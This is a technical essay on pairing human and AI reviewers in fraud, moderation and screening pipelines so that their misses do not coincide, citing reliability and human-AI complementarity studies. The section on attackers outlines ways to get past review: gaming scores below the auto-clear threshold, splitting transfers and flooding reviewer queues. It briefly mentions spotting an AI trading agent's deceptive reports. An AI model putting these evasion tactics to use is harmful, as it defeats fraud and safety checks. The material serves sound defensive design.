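# Designing review pipelines so that human and AI reviewers do not fail on the same cases

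## How a review pipeline works and how its layers fail together

A review pipeline is a process in which a model, a person or both decide each case under a fixed set of rules. The case might be a card payment, a social media post, a photo attached to a refund claim or a mammogram. Banks, platforms and screening programmes use review pipelines because they have far more cases than their staff can review, so software handles most of them and people handle the rest. A bad case is one the organisation would want to stop. A layer is a stage that can stop a bad case, and it misses one by letting it through. The pipelines discussed here have two layers, a model and a group of human reviewers.

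Two layers of review, one human and one AI, are often safer than one, which is the usual argument for having both. But the second layer helps only if both can act on the same case, and only to the extent that they miss different cases. In many real pipelines they can't both act on the same case, and then it hardly matters whether they would miss different ones.

### Scores, thresholds and queues

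The model gives every case a score, typically between 0 and 1, with higher scores for cases more likely to be bad. The pipeline approves cases that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper threshold, and puts the rest in a queue for human review. Passing a case from the model to a person is called deferral, and a case that the model approves and no person sees is called an auto-cleared case. The rule that sorts the cases is called the router. In simple pipelines, the router is just the two thresholds. More elaborate routers learn from the errors of both the model and the people, a method called learning to defer.

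*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) sets out the arithmetic for choosing thresholds. It assumes calibrated scores, meaning that about 30% of the cases scored 0.3 really are bad. The expected number of misses among auto-cleared cases is then the sum of all the scores below the lower threshold, so 10,000 cases scored at 0.001 add up to ten expected misses. The workload is the number of cases between the thresholds. The designer looks for the pair of thresholds that yields the most correct decisions within a fixed budget of reviews. If the goal is plain accuracy, people should review the cases scored nearest 0.5. This method is useful for planning, but it also assumes that the human reviewers are perfect, which rules out joint failures, meaning bad cases that both layers miss or would miss if both saw them.

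Working pipelines use these parts in different ways. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes platforms that send everything to a moderator with the score as a guide, others that send only content near the threshold, and small operators that rely on the threshold alone. Staffing often determines the threshold. In the simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), moderators review the highest-scoring posts, up to a limit set by the number of moderators and their hourly pace. *PinSieve* (2026), by Gao, Wu and colleagues, describes a model that Pinterest uses on items that cheaper filters could not settle. The model passes low-scoring items and escalates the rest to people. It raised the share passed automatically from about 20% to 42%, with a slightly lower estimated miss rate. Pinterest can estimate that rate because staff label a sample of the passed items.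 Without the sample, it would have what statisticians call selective labels, where outcomes are known only for the cases that past decisions made observable.

Where the lower threshold is set can matter as much as how good the model is. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 36 harmful posts that Bluesky's automatic labelling had missed. The classifier had scored 22 of them between 0.55 and the cutoff. A lower cutoff of 0.55 for human review would have sent those 22 to a reviewer.

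The last part of the pipeline is appeals, where a customer or user can contest a block and get a person to look again. This reverses some wrong blocks. Appeals don't catch misses, because a fraudster whose payment went through has no reason to appeal.

### One reviewer or two

From here on, the example is a pipeline that receives 100,000 cases a day, of which 500 are bad. Its human team can review 2,000 cases a day, so the router sends them the 2,000 highest-scoring cases and the model auto-clears the other 98,000. For simplicity, the upper threshold is switched off, so the model never blocks a case without human review. Suppose the model misses 5% of bad cases. Then 25 of the 500 bad cases are auto-cleared, about one in every 3,900 auto-cleared cases, and the other 475 are in the human queue along with 1,525 good ones.

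This is exclusive routing, in which only one reviewer's decision counts for each case. The model decides the 98,000 and people decide the 2,000. If people miss 20% of the 475 bad cases they see, they let through 95. Together with the model's 25, the pipeline misses 120 bad cases a day, more than the 100 people would miss at the same rate if they could review everything themselves. The second layer saves a huge amount of labour, but neither layer catches the other's misses.

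Overlapping review, in which two reviewers look at the same case, protects against misses only if either reviewer can stop the case alone. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) uses the example of a nuclear plant with two separate safety channels, each able to shut the reactor down whatever the other does. In a review pipeline, if the model's flag alone could stop a case, the 1,525 good cases in the queue would all stay blocked, so most operators let a person overrule the flag. The flag then only refers the case to that person and can't stop it alone. Having a person also look at every auto-cleared case would take 100,000 reviews a day, fifty times the capacity, so a designer can add overlap only in small amounts.

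Some pipelines allow a second check only on cases that the first layer does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. In its combined scheme, cases that the AI flags go to a reviewer and get no ordinary review afterwards, while unflagged cases may still be selected for ordinary review. The scheme is more sensitive to reviewers failing to correct flagged errors than to the AI failing to flag errors. This makes sense because ordinary review can still catch an error that the AI misses, but not a flagged error that the reviewer fails to correct.

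Exclusive routing does worse against an attacker than it does on average. If a fraud ring learns to build payments that score just under the lower threshold, no person will see them, even if human reviewers would have caught every one. The two layers' different weaknesses don't help here, because the attacker has to fool only the layer that handles the payment. Low error correlation starts to help when both layers can act on the same case.

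### How often both layers miss

Where both can act, the quantity that matters is the probability that both miss the same bad case. Write pM for the share of bad cases the model misses and pH for the share people miss. Then

P(both miss) = pM · pH + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two kinds of miss fall on the same cases. If they fall independently it is zero, and multiplication gives the right answer. Rescaling the covariance gives the error correlation φ, a number from −1 to 1 on which 0 means no association:

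P(both miss) = pM · pH + φ · √[pM(1 − pM) · pH(1 − pH)]

All of these rates refer to bad cases only. A layer makes a different kind of error on good cases, so including those cases changes φ and can make it meaningless for this purpose.

If their errors are independent, the model that misses 5% of bad cases and the people who miss 20% both miss 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, which is 5 of the day's 500 bad cases. Even a φ of 0.2 adds 0.2 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.80), or about 0.017, to the probability that both miss. This raises it to about 2.7%, or 14 cases a day.

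The same result looks quite different as a conditional failure rate, the share of cases missed by one layer that the other layer also misses. Dividing 2.7% by 5% gives 55%. People who miss one bad case in five overall miss more than half of the ones that got past the model. An auditor who hears "the correlation is only 0.2" will probably relax, and one who hears "people miss 55% of what the model misses" will not. (The rate depends on direction. Of the cases people miss, the model also misses only about 14%.)

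φ has a further awkward property, which is that its ceiling moves with the miss rates. At 5% and 20% it cannot exceed about 0.46, even if people miss every last case that the model misses. Improve the model until it misses only 1%, leave people at 20%, and the ceiling drops to about 0.20. The φ of 0.2 that meant 55% a moment ago now means that people catch practically nothing the model lets through. Nobody should compare φ between two pipelines, or between this year's model and last year's, without the miss rates beside it.

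Exclusive routing can also make total misses fall as correlation rises. If the people's overall miss rate stays at 20% and φ rises from 0 to 0.2, the example pipeline's daily misses fall from 120 to about 111, because more of the cases people would miss never reach them. A manager who measured only total misses in an exclusive pipeline could therefore see the numbers improve while the layers became more alike.

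Even so, it is common to multiply the reviewers' miss rates as if their errors were independent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) rightly argues that safety depends on how often the human and the AI fail together, rather than on the accuracy of either. It then takes a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70%, and multiplies their miss rates, 20% and 30%, to get a joint failure rate of 6%. At φ = 0.2, the rate would be 9.7%. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) notes that research on human–AI teams often assumes independent errors. It defends the assumption for easy cases, where human mistakes are rare slips, but grants that it can fail when the person and the model share systematic weaknesses. The cases that a decent model misses are unlikely to be easy, so this defense probably does not apply to them.

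*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical hospital that checks 1,000 cases and finds the clinician wrong in 9.5%, the model wrong in 7.5% and both wrong in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so joint errors are 2.1 times as common as expected, even though the correlation between their errors (φ) is only about 0.1. The clinician is wrong on 20% of the cases the model gets wrong, compared with 9.5% of all cases.

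Detectors of AI-written text can fail on the same cases. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that, on the RAID benchmark, the detector Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that another detector from the same developer had missed, but only 4% of those the other detector had caught. Pangram 4 was therefore much less reliable on the texts the other detector missed, which are the ones a second detector is most needed to catch.

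### Why reviewers who never talk still fail together

Human and AI reviewers can make the same mistakes even when they work separately and neither sees the other's verdict. Software engineers in the 1970s and 1980s hoped that separate work would produce independent errors. In their method, called N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, even mediocre programs would combine into a very reliable system.

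John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and was told not to discuss the work. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults everywhere. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

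Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that independent failures would have produced 127 such inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. In their preliminary analysis, the common faults all involved programs from both universities, so a shared campus does not explain them. Four programmers, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true mathematically but not at the limited precision the task used.

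That experiment used one small task and student programmers, and the paper warns against generalising too far. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with AI coding agents and reports a similar result. Agents from several vendors received the same specification and produced 48 working programs in three languages. More than one program failed on 429 inputs, against 115 expected. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

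Despite both results, a second opinion still helps. When Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Knight and Leveson's programs also did about ten times better on average in voting trios than alone, according to Littlewood and colleagues. These gains are much smaller than multiplying the programs' individual failure rates would suggest. The Centre for Software Reliability's *Research on Diversity and Software Fault Tolerance at the CSR* gives the practical rule that two channels each failing once in a thousand demands do not make a system that fails once in a million.

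The explanation is a short piece of probability theory. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked it out at NASA. Give each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs written separately fail on that particular input with probability θ(x)², exactly as independence requires. Average over all inputs, though, and the probability that both fail is

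(average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, programs that fail independently on each input still fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict. The same logic applies to two checks on one item. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) explains that if one check has missed a fault, the fault is probably hard to detect, so the next check is more likely to miss it too.

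The running example shows that differences in case difficulty are enough to make the two layers fail together. Suppose 50 of the day's 500 bad cases are hard and 450 are ordinary. The model misses 40% of the hard cases and about 1% of the ordinary ones. People would miss 65% of the hard cases and 15% of the ordinary ones. Within each group, the two layers' errors are independent.

| | Hard | Ordinary | All |
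|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Model misses | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| People would miss | 32.5 | 67.5 | 100 |
| Both would miss | 13 | 0.75 | 13.75 |

The overall miss rates are still 5% and 20%, both layers miss 2.75% of cases, and φ is 0.2. The one case in ten that is hard for both layers is enough to produce this correlation, even though neither layer copies the other and they share no quirks.

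Eckhardt and Lee's version is pessimistic because it gives both reviewers the same difficulty function. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) lets the two functions differ, so a case that is hard for one reviewer may be easy for the other. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two functions, which can be small or even negative. If people in the table instead missed only 5% of the 50 cases the model struggles with and about 22% of the others, they would still miss 100 in all, but both layers would miss only about 2 of the same cases a day, fewer than the 5 expected under independence. This is the theoretical case for pairing people with models and for deliberately seeking diversity.

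It is unclear how often failures are negatively correlated in practice. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues cited negative correlation in one experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they called rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming it in a real system, so a designer who wants to claim it needs measurements from that system.

The evidence on people and models is somewhere in between. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 lay participants and four AI models photographs of damaged goods, spoiled food and the like, some real and some synthetic, of the sort that turns up in refund disputes. Whether people were right on an image correlated at 0.26 to 0.34 with whether a given model was, while the models correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84. Different kinds of reviewer do differ, then, much as Littlewood and Miller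 would hope. (These correlations cover real and synthetic images together, so they are not φ for misses alone.)

Yet some images were hard for both people and models. People caught 93% of the fakes from the image generator Qwen-Image-Plus, and the models caught 98% on average. For Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the figures were 48.5% and 6%. Across all six generators, people missed about 35% of the fakes and the average model missed about 56%. If those misses were independent, a person and a model would both miss roughly 20% of the fakes. Assuming independence only within each generator, then averaging across generators, gives about 26%. The increase comes entirely from some generators' fakes being harder for both to catch, and doesn't include any other weaknesses that people and models might share.

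### What an attacker can aim at

All of these formulas assume that bad cases arrive in some natural mix, but an attacker can choose which cases to submit. If he tries a few image generators and keeps the one that works, all his cases are hard, and the averages no longer apply to him. In the table, the model misses 40% of hard cases and people miss 65%, so a fraudster who submits only hard cases gets 26% of them through even if both reviewers check every case. That is nearly ten times the overall rate, although φ within the hard group is exactly zero. A low correlation measured on last month's cases is therefore weak evidence that the pipeline will stop an attacker. A better measure for a security audit is the transfer rate, the share of attacks built to defeat one layer that also defeat the other.

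He has three targets. The most obvious is the model, which he attacks by altering the case until its score drops below the lower threshold. This route is attractive in the running example because 98,000 cases a day score below that threshold and no person reviews them.

An attacker can target the router separately from the model, even though a pipeline with simple thresholds uses one score both to decide cases and to route them. Suppose a bank sends every payment above a certain amount to a person. A thief can split a large transfer into several small ones and so avoid human review without making any of them look more innocent to the model. A thief can also seek out human review. If he has forged papers that would fool people but not software, he may get his case into the human queue by adding something odd that pushes the score into the middle band.

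An attacker can also target the human reviewers, either by preparing evidence that persuades a tired reviewer who has only a minute to spare or by using up the reviewers' time. If reviewers can handle 2,000 cases a day and 1,525 good cases are already in the queue, a few hundred extra submissions that look suspicious but turn out to be harmless are enough to crowd out harmful ones.

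## Choosing reviewers and evidence whose errors overlap little

A designer can choose who reviews the cases an attacker chooses to submit, what each reviewer looks at and what each one learned from. Pairing the most accurate model with the most accurate team of people can still work badly, because both may miss the same cases.

### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe three ways to make the layers of a security system differ.

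Separation means keeping the layers from influencing each other. In a review pipeline, human reviewers would decide without seeing the model's score (blind review), and the staff who build the model would not also write the reviewers' guidance. At best, separation would make the layers' errors independent, but Littlewood and Strigini don't expect designers to achieve this, because both layers still face the same hard cases.

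Forced diversity means making the layers different on purpose, without knowing exactly which shared mistakes this will remove. A bank might give its reviewers evidence that the model never sees, or train the model on customers' disputes instead of reviewers' verdicts. At best, the two layers' errors become negatively correlated, and in theory the layers never miss the same case.

Tailored diversity takes more knowledge, because the designer has to find out which cases one layer misses and choose the other layer to be strong on those. The ideal is again zero joint failures, though some cases will probably get past both layers.

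How much this helps depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, attacking all 13 takes about 13 times the work of attacking one. If they all run software with the same hidden flaw, the other 12 add almost no work. A review pipeline has the same problem when the model and the human reviewer both rely on a photo supplied by the claimant, since one good fake fools both. If the reviewer phones the shop instead, the attacker has to fool the shop as well.

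Tailoring can mean choosing the less accurate reviewer. Suppose the 500 daily bad cases in the running example fall into three types, and the operator is choosing between two human teams. Team A consists of generalists who miss 20% of all bad cases. Team B misses 24% but has training in spotting fake photos. Assume that within each type, the model's misses are independent of each team's misses.

| | Bad cases | Model misses | Team A would miss | Team B would miss | Model and A both miss | Model and B both miss |
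|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cards | 300 | 3 | 45 | 75 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Hijacked accounts | 150 | 3 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Fake refund photos | 50 | 19 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 12.35 | 2.85 |
| All | 500 | 25 | 100 | 120 | 13.25 | 4.35 |

Team B is worse by the usual measure, yet it leaves a third as many joint failures. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks: the best pair need not be the two best detectors. Their formula adds up the attack types:

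P(both miss) = Σ P(type i) · [pM,i · pH,i + covariance within type i]

Here pM,i and pH,i are the two layers' miss rates on type i. The covariance within a type is hard to know, but there is an upper limit that doesn't need it, because two layers cannot both miss more cases of a type than the better one misses alone:

P(both miss) ≤ Σ P(type i) · min(pM,i, pH,i)

With Team B, the model and the team would both miss at most 13.5 cases a day, however much their errors overlap within each type. With Team A the limit is 25, which is every case the model misses, so the limit does not guarantee that Team A would catch any of them.

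Often nobody has such figures when the choice has to be made. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, show that forcing diversity is then a good choice. Suppose one method of building a model produces a bad product 5% of the time and another 50% of the time, and the buyer doesn't know which is which. Both products are bad 2.5% of the time if the buyer buys one from each method, and 7.6% of the time if the buyer picks a method at random for each purchase. Choosing freely is better than buying one of each only if the buyer picks the better method more than 76% of the time. If the buyer does know which method is better, two products from that method look safer on this arithmetic, but they may share more mistakes, and Popov and colleagues have no theory for determining which effect is larger.

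They also re-examined the 27 missile-interceptor programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment, pairing each program from one university with each from the other. The average pair failed about 30 times as often as independence would predict, but still only 1/64 as often as the average single program. Pairs varied widely. Of the 90 pairs in which both programs had faults, 54 never failed on the same input. A designer who can test several candidate pairs therefore has a fair chance of finding one that does much better than average.

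### What makes reviewers miss the same cases

The most obvious cause of overlapping errors is shared evidence. If the model and the person reviewing a transaction both see only the amount, the billing address and the customer's history, a fraudster who gets those right will fool both. The most useful evidence is the kind the submitter doesn't control, such as a call to a phone number the bank already had.

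Shared labels are easier to overlook. Suppose reviewers pass 65% of fake refund photos, and the model's builders use the reviewers' verdicts as training data. Then 65% of the fakes in that data are labeled "good", and the better the model fits the data, the more closely it reproduces the reviewers' mistakes. Blind review doesn't help, because the reviewers' verdicts already influenced the model during training. The remedy is to take at least some labels from other sources, such as disputed payments, confirmed reports from shops or the findings of a separate investigation team. These sources also miss cases (a customer who never notices a charge won't dispute it), but they're less likely to miss the same ones as the reviewers.

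Instructions can cause shared errors too. If a policy omits gift cards, reviewers who follow it and a model prompted with it may both approve fraudulent gift-card purchases. Working conditions can also cause shared errors. On a holiday weekend, the model may misjudge unusual purchases when the reviewers are most rushed. Littlewood and Strigini recommend counting such conditions as part of the attack type, so "stolen card, busy day" gets its own row.

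Models from different vendors may have learned from much the same material. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests three reasons why their errors agree: overlapping training data from the public internet, similar fine-tuning on human feedback, and similar architecture. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) likewise attribute the poor record of human–AI teams to shared training data, similar rules of thumb and correlated biases. Neither paper measures how much each cause contributes.

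If a reviewer pastes each case into a chatbot and copies its answer, a second model has replaced the human reviewer, and management may not know. Even a reviewer who only consults the chatbot can go wrong by treating its opinion as independent. For example, both opinions may rest on the same matching address, which the reviewer then counts twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that this mistake does no harm when the person's and the AI's information don't overlap, and does more harm as the overlap grows.

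### How far people and models differ in practice

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included checking facts, judging whether a chatbot's message was deceptive and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an order. The 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements. Three raters answered each item, and their most common answer counted as the human committee's answer.

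The committees were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The committee alone was right on 12.7% of items, Sonnet alone on 15.5%, and neither on 22.0%. A selector that always picked a right answer when either source had one would therefore score 78.0%. If the errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only 13% of items, so people and models share many mistakes. They share fewer than two models do, though. On the items held back for testing, the correlation between errors (φ) was 0.41 for human–model pairs and 0.60 for Sonnet paired with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

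The Team B effect appears in real data. The committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though Gemini was more accurate overall.

These figures combine misses and false alarms, but which of the two people helped with depended on the task. On one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe orders that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet caught only two that people accepted. Adding people there would catch many more unsafe orders. In reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips, people cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet had wrongly flagged, but they caught none of the deceptive ones it missed, and Sonnet caught four that they missed. Adding people there would reduce false alarms but would not help catch the deceptive reports that Sonnet misses.

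The raters were not trained fraud analysts or moderators, and Shi and colleagues selected tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. Errors may overlap differently on easier tasks.

They also tested giving raters help from a model. In one version, Sonnet offered three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. On the items Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, the share of committees with the right answer fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so the conditional failure rate rose from 63% to 79%. Accuracy on the items Sonnet got right rose by 7.3 points, so overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. A manager who watched only overall accuracy would not have noticed that committees had lost nearly half of their right answers on the items Sonnet got wrong. In another version, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, and the share of committees with the right answer on the items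 Gemini got wrong fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The comparison is observational, however. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that raters were randomly assigned to one or the other. Most of the instructions they checked didn't say whether raters could search the web, so some "unassisted" raters may have used a search engine or a chatbot. On two of the factual datasets, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped raters, so some of the fall may come from poor advice rather than from people copying Sonnet's usual mistakes.

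The researchers also found no good way to exploit the differences that remained. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–model pairing. Routing averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source, even when they picked the best policy for each combination after seeing the test results. The perfect selector's gain of 12.7 points depends on knowing which source is right.

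### When combining can beat the better reviewer

Guo and colleagues studied when a selector without that knowledge can still succeed. Their theorem covers yes-or-no decisions in which the person and the model each give an answer and a confidence. Each confidence comes from a noisy signal that follows one bell curve for bad cases and another, with the same spread, for good ones. A rule may use the answers and confidences in any way. According to the theorem, some rule can beat the better reviewer if and only if the correlation between the two reviewers' errors is below a threshold ρ*.

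Combining two reviewers' judgments can only help where they disagree. As the correlation rises, disagreements become rarer, and in a larger share of them neither reviewer is confident. Confidence is then a poor guide to who is right. Once the correlation passes the threshold, the best rule is to always follow the more accurate reviewer.

The idea is sensible, but the number is much less useful. When both reviewers have the same accuracy a, the published formula reduces to

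ρ* = a² / (1 − a)

This gives a limit of 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 3.2 at 80%. No correlation can exceed 1, so the formula rules nothing out once accuracy passes about 62%. Yet Guo and colleagues write that two reviewers with 80% accuracy need a correlation below 0.8. That figure comes from the approximation ρ* ≈ a, which holds only near 50% accuracy, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the formula is exact only near chance. Few people would deploy reviewers with near-chance accuracy, so a designer shouldn't use ρ* as a pass mark.

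Results from 4,000 human–model pairs on an image-labelling task give some support to the general pattern. Pairs below the predicted threshold gained 4.2% on average from combining, while those above it gained 0.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The theorem doesn't cover discussions in which people come up with new answers, and it assumes that confidence is informative. Guo and colleagues warn that language models that are almost always confident break this assumption.

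A simpler condition does not assume normal distributions. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, consider any process that keeps an answer when the person and the model agree on it. Such a process outperforms both of them if and only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements where it sides with the person, and the model is right in more than half of those where it sides with the model. Otherwise, overruling one of them does more harm than good.

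They checked this against seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then decided. The final decisions were more accurate than both the unaided doctors and the AI in only three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, who were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. In a study of knee scans, for example, the final decision sided with the radiologist against the AI 440 times and was right 202 times (46%). Final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. In a study of bowel lesions, one of the three successes, doctors who kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed were right 79% of the time. The final decisions were 80% accurate, compared with 77% for the doctors alone and 73% for the AI. An operator can run the same check on its own reviewers' past disagreements if it later learned the correct answers.

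Both results concern overall accuracy when each case gets one final answer. If either reviewer can block a case alone, a bank may accept more false alarms, and even a drop in overall accuracy, to stop more fraud.

### Asking a model to think differently

If a model's errors are too similar to people's, the easiest remedy would be a new prompt. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) tested this remedy on forecasting. Its theory concerns a person who doesn't know exactly how good the model is. If the model is at least somewhat informative and its errors are negatively correlated with the person's, some way of using it is guaranteed to improve the person's forecasts. If the correlation is positive, the guarantee holds only when the model is informative enough, and the person's own forecasts noisy enough, to outweigh the errors they share.

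Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments.

The researchers tried prompts that told the model to correct likely human errors, to argue against the obvious view, to reason differently from its own first attempt or from the human forecasters, or to rely on a restricted set of information. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments turned the correlation negative, from 0.216 to −0.338. The same prompt cut the ForecastBench correlation to 0.498, while the other prompts left it at 0.966 or higher. Even on the social science experiments, combining the contrarian model's forecasts with human forecasts already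 corrected for systematic bias reduced the squared error only from 0.0052 to 0.0049.

These correlations aren't comparable with φ for missed cases. A forecasting error is the forecast minus what happened, so an event that surprises everyone counts as a shared error even if the forecasters have nothing in common. The ForecastBench figure needs extra caution because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% to every question would have scored no worse than 0.25. The prompting result is more useful to a designer than the exact correlations. Telling a model to be different doesn't reliably make it different, so anyone who relies on such a prompt should measure its effect.

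### Whether a second model can replace a person

Measurements from the past two years don't support replacing human reviewers with a second model, even one from another vendor, though an operator may want to because people are slow and expensive.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven vendors 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average φ between two models was 0.391. A standard formula turns this into a number of effectively independent votes, where k is the number of models:

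k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The nine models provided about as much independent information as two independent models would. All nine were wrong on the same 51 questions, though we would expect fewer than one such question if their errors were independent. Using models from different vendors didn't solve the problem. The three most similar pairs each contained models from two vendors, and keeping only the best model from each vendor reduced the equivalent number of independent models to 1.9. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

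Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This comparison probably favors people, because the correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 human annotators and the estimate treats those annotators as interchangeable. A stronger finding is that question difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the model panel's shortfall against independent voting. Many of the models' shared errors were therefore on questions that were not especially hard for people, which is a good reason to keep a person in the pair.

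Other studies had similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that neither model family, prompt style nor training seed explained the shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, though these correlations have the same built-in overlap as Byun and Wilder's. In Tan and colleagues' study of faked photographs, models resembled one another far more than they resembled people.

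*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, as did models with the same architecture. If an operator upgrades both review models, each could become more accurate while the second catches a smaller share of what the first misses.

Some of the measured similarity between reviewers' errors comes from the test format. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models on multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. Anyone comparing reviewers on multiple-choice tasks should shuffle the options first.

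Shi and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how many more bad cases would be missed if a second model replaced a human reviewer. Suppose every reviewer misses 20% of bad cases. At the reported human–model φ of 0.41, a person would catch 47 of every 100 bad cases that the first model missed. At the reported model–model φ of 0.60, a second model would catch 32.

A second model complements the first less well than people do, but it can check every case, which people can't. In the running example, the first model auto-clears 98,000 cases a day, including 25 bad ones. A second model that caught a third of those 25 would stop about eight. If it also flagged 1% of the good cases, it would add about 980 cases to a human queue with room for 2,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what people would have caught by using those reviews on other cases. A second model makes more sense as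 an extra check on cases people can't review than as a replacement for human reviewers.

### A checklist for comparing pairs of reviewers

1. List the evidence each reviewer sees and mark everything the submitter controls. Prefer a pair in which at least one reviewer has evidence that the submitter can't easily fake.
2. Find out where each model's training labels came from. If they came from the human reviewers in the pair, look for another source, or expect the model to share their blind spots.
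3. Ask which AI tools the human reviewers use, and which models those tools run on. Check usage logs too, since people may not mention a chatbot.
4. Give both reviewers the same set of known bad cases, and don't let either see the other's answer. Have the people work with their usual tools and time limits.
5. Count misses separately from false alarms. A partner that only corrects false alarms will not stop more attacks.
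6. Break the misses down by attack type, including working conditions such as busy days. For each pair, add up the cases that both reviewers missed, and compare pairs on that total before looking at individual accuracy.
7. Look at the worst attack type as well as the total, because an attacker who finds it will send little else.
8. Work out the upper limit from the better reviewer's misses on each type. If the limit is already low enough, the pair is acceptable even if the two reviewers' errors overlap completely within each type.
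9. Estimate how many extra false alarms the second reviewer would create, and whether anyone has time to handle them.
10. If there is no data yet, choose reviewers who differ in evidence and labels first. A different vendor or a new prompt is a weaker guarantee.
11. Repeat the comparison whenever a vendor replaces a model, the builders retrain one or the reviewers get a new tool.

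## Deciding which cases go to the model and which to people

After choosing the reviewers, a designer needs a router to divide the cases among them. Routers range from a single confidence threshold to models that predict how well each human reviewer will do on each case.

### From a confidence threshold to the person's errors

The oldest method comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose each error costs 1 and handing a case to someone else costs a fixed amount c. If the model is right on a case with probability p, letting it decide costs 1 − p on average. As Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put it, the model should then decide only if it is at least 1 − c confident:

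p ≥ 1 − c

With c = 0.1, the model decides every case on which it is at least 90% confident, and people get the rest.

Chow's rule needs only calibrated scores, so it is easy to run. But the fixed c has to account for both the person's errors and their time, so the rule assumes that people are equally good at every kind of case. In the running example, Team A's generalists would miss 15% of stolen cards and 65% of fake refund photos, but Chow's rule would send them a doubtful photo as readily as a doubtful card payment.

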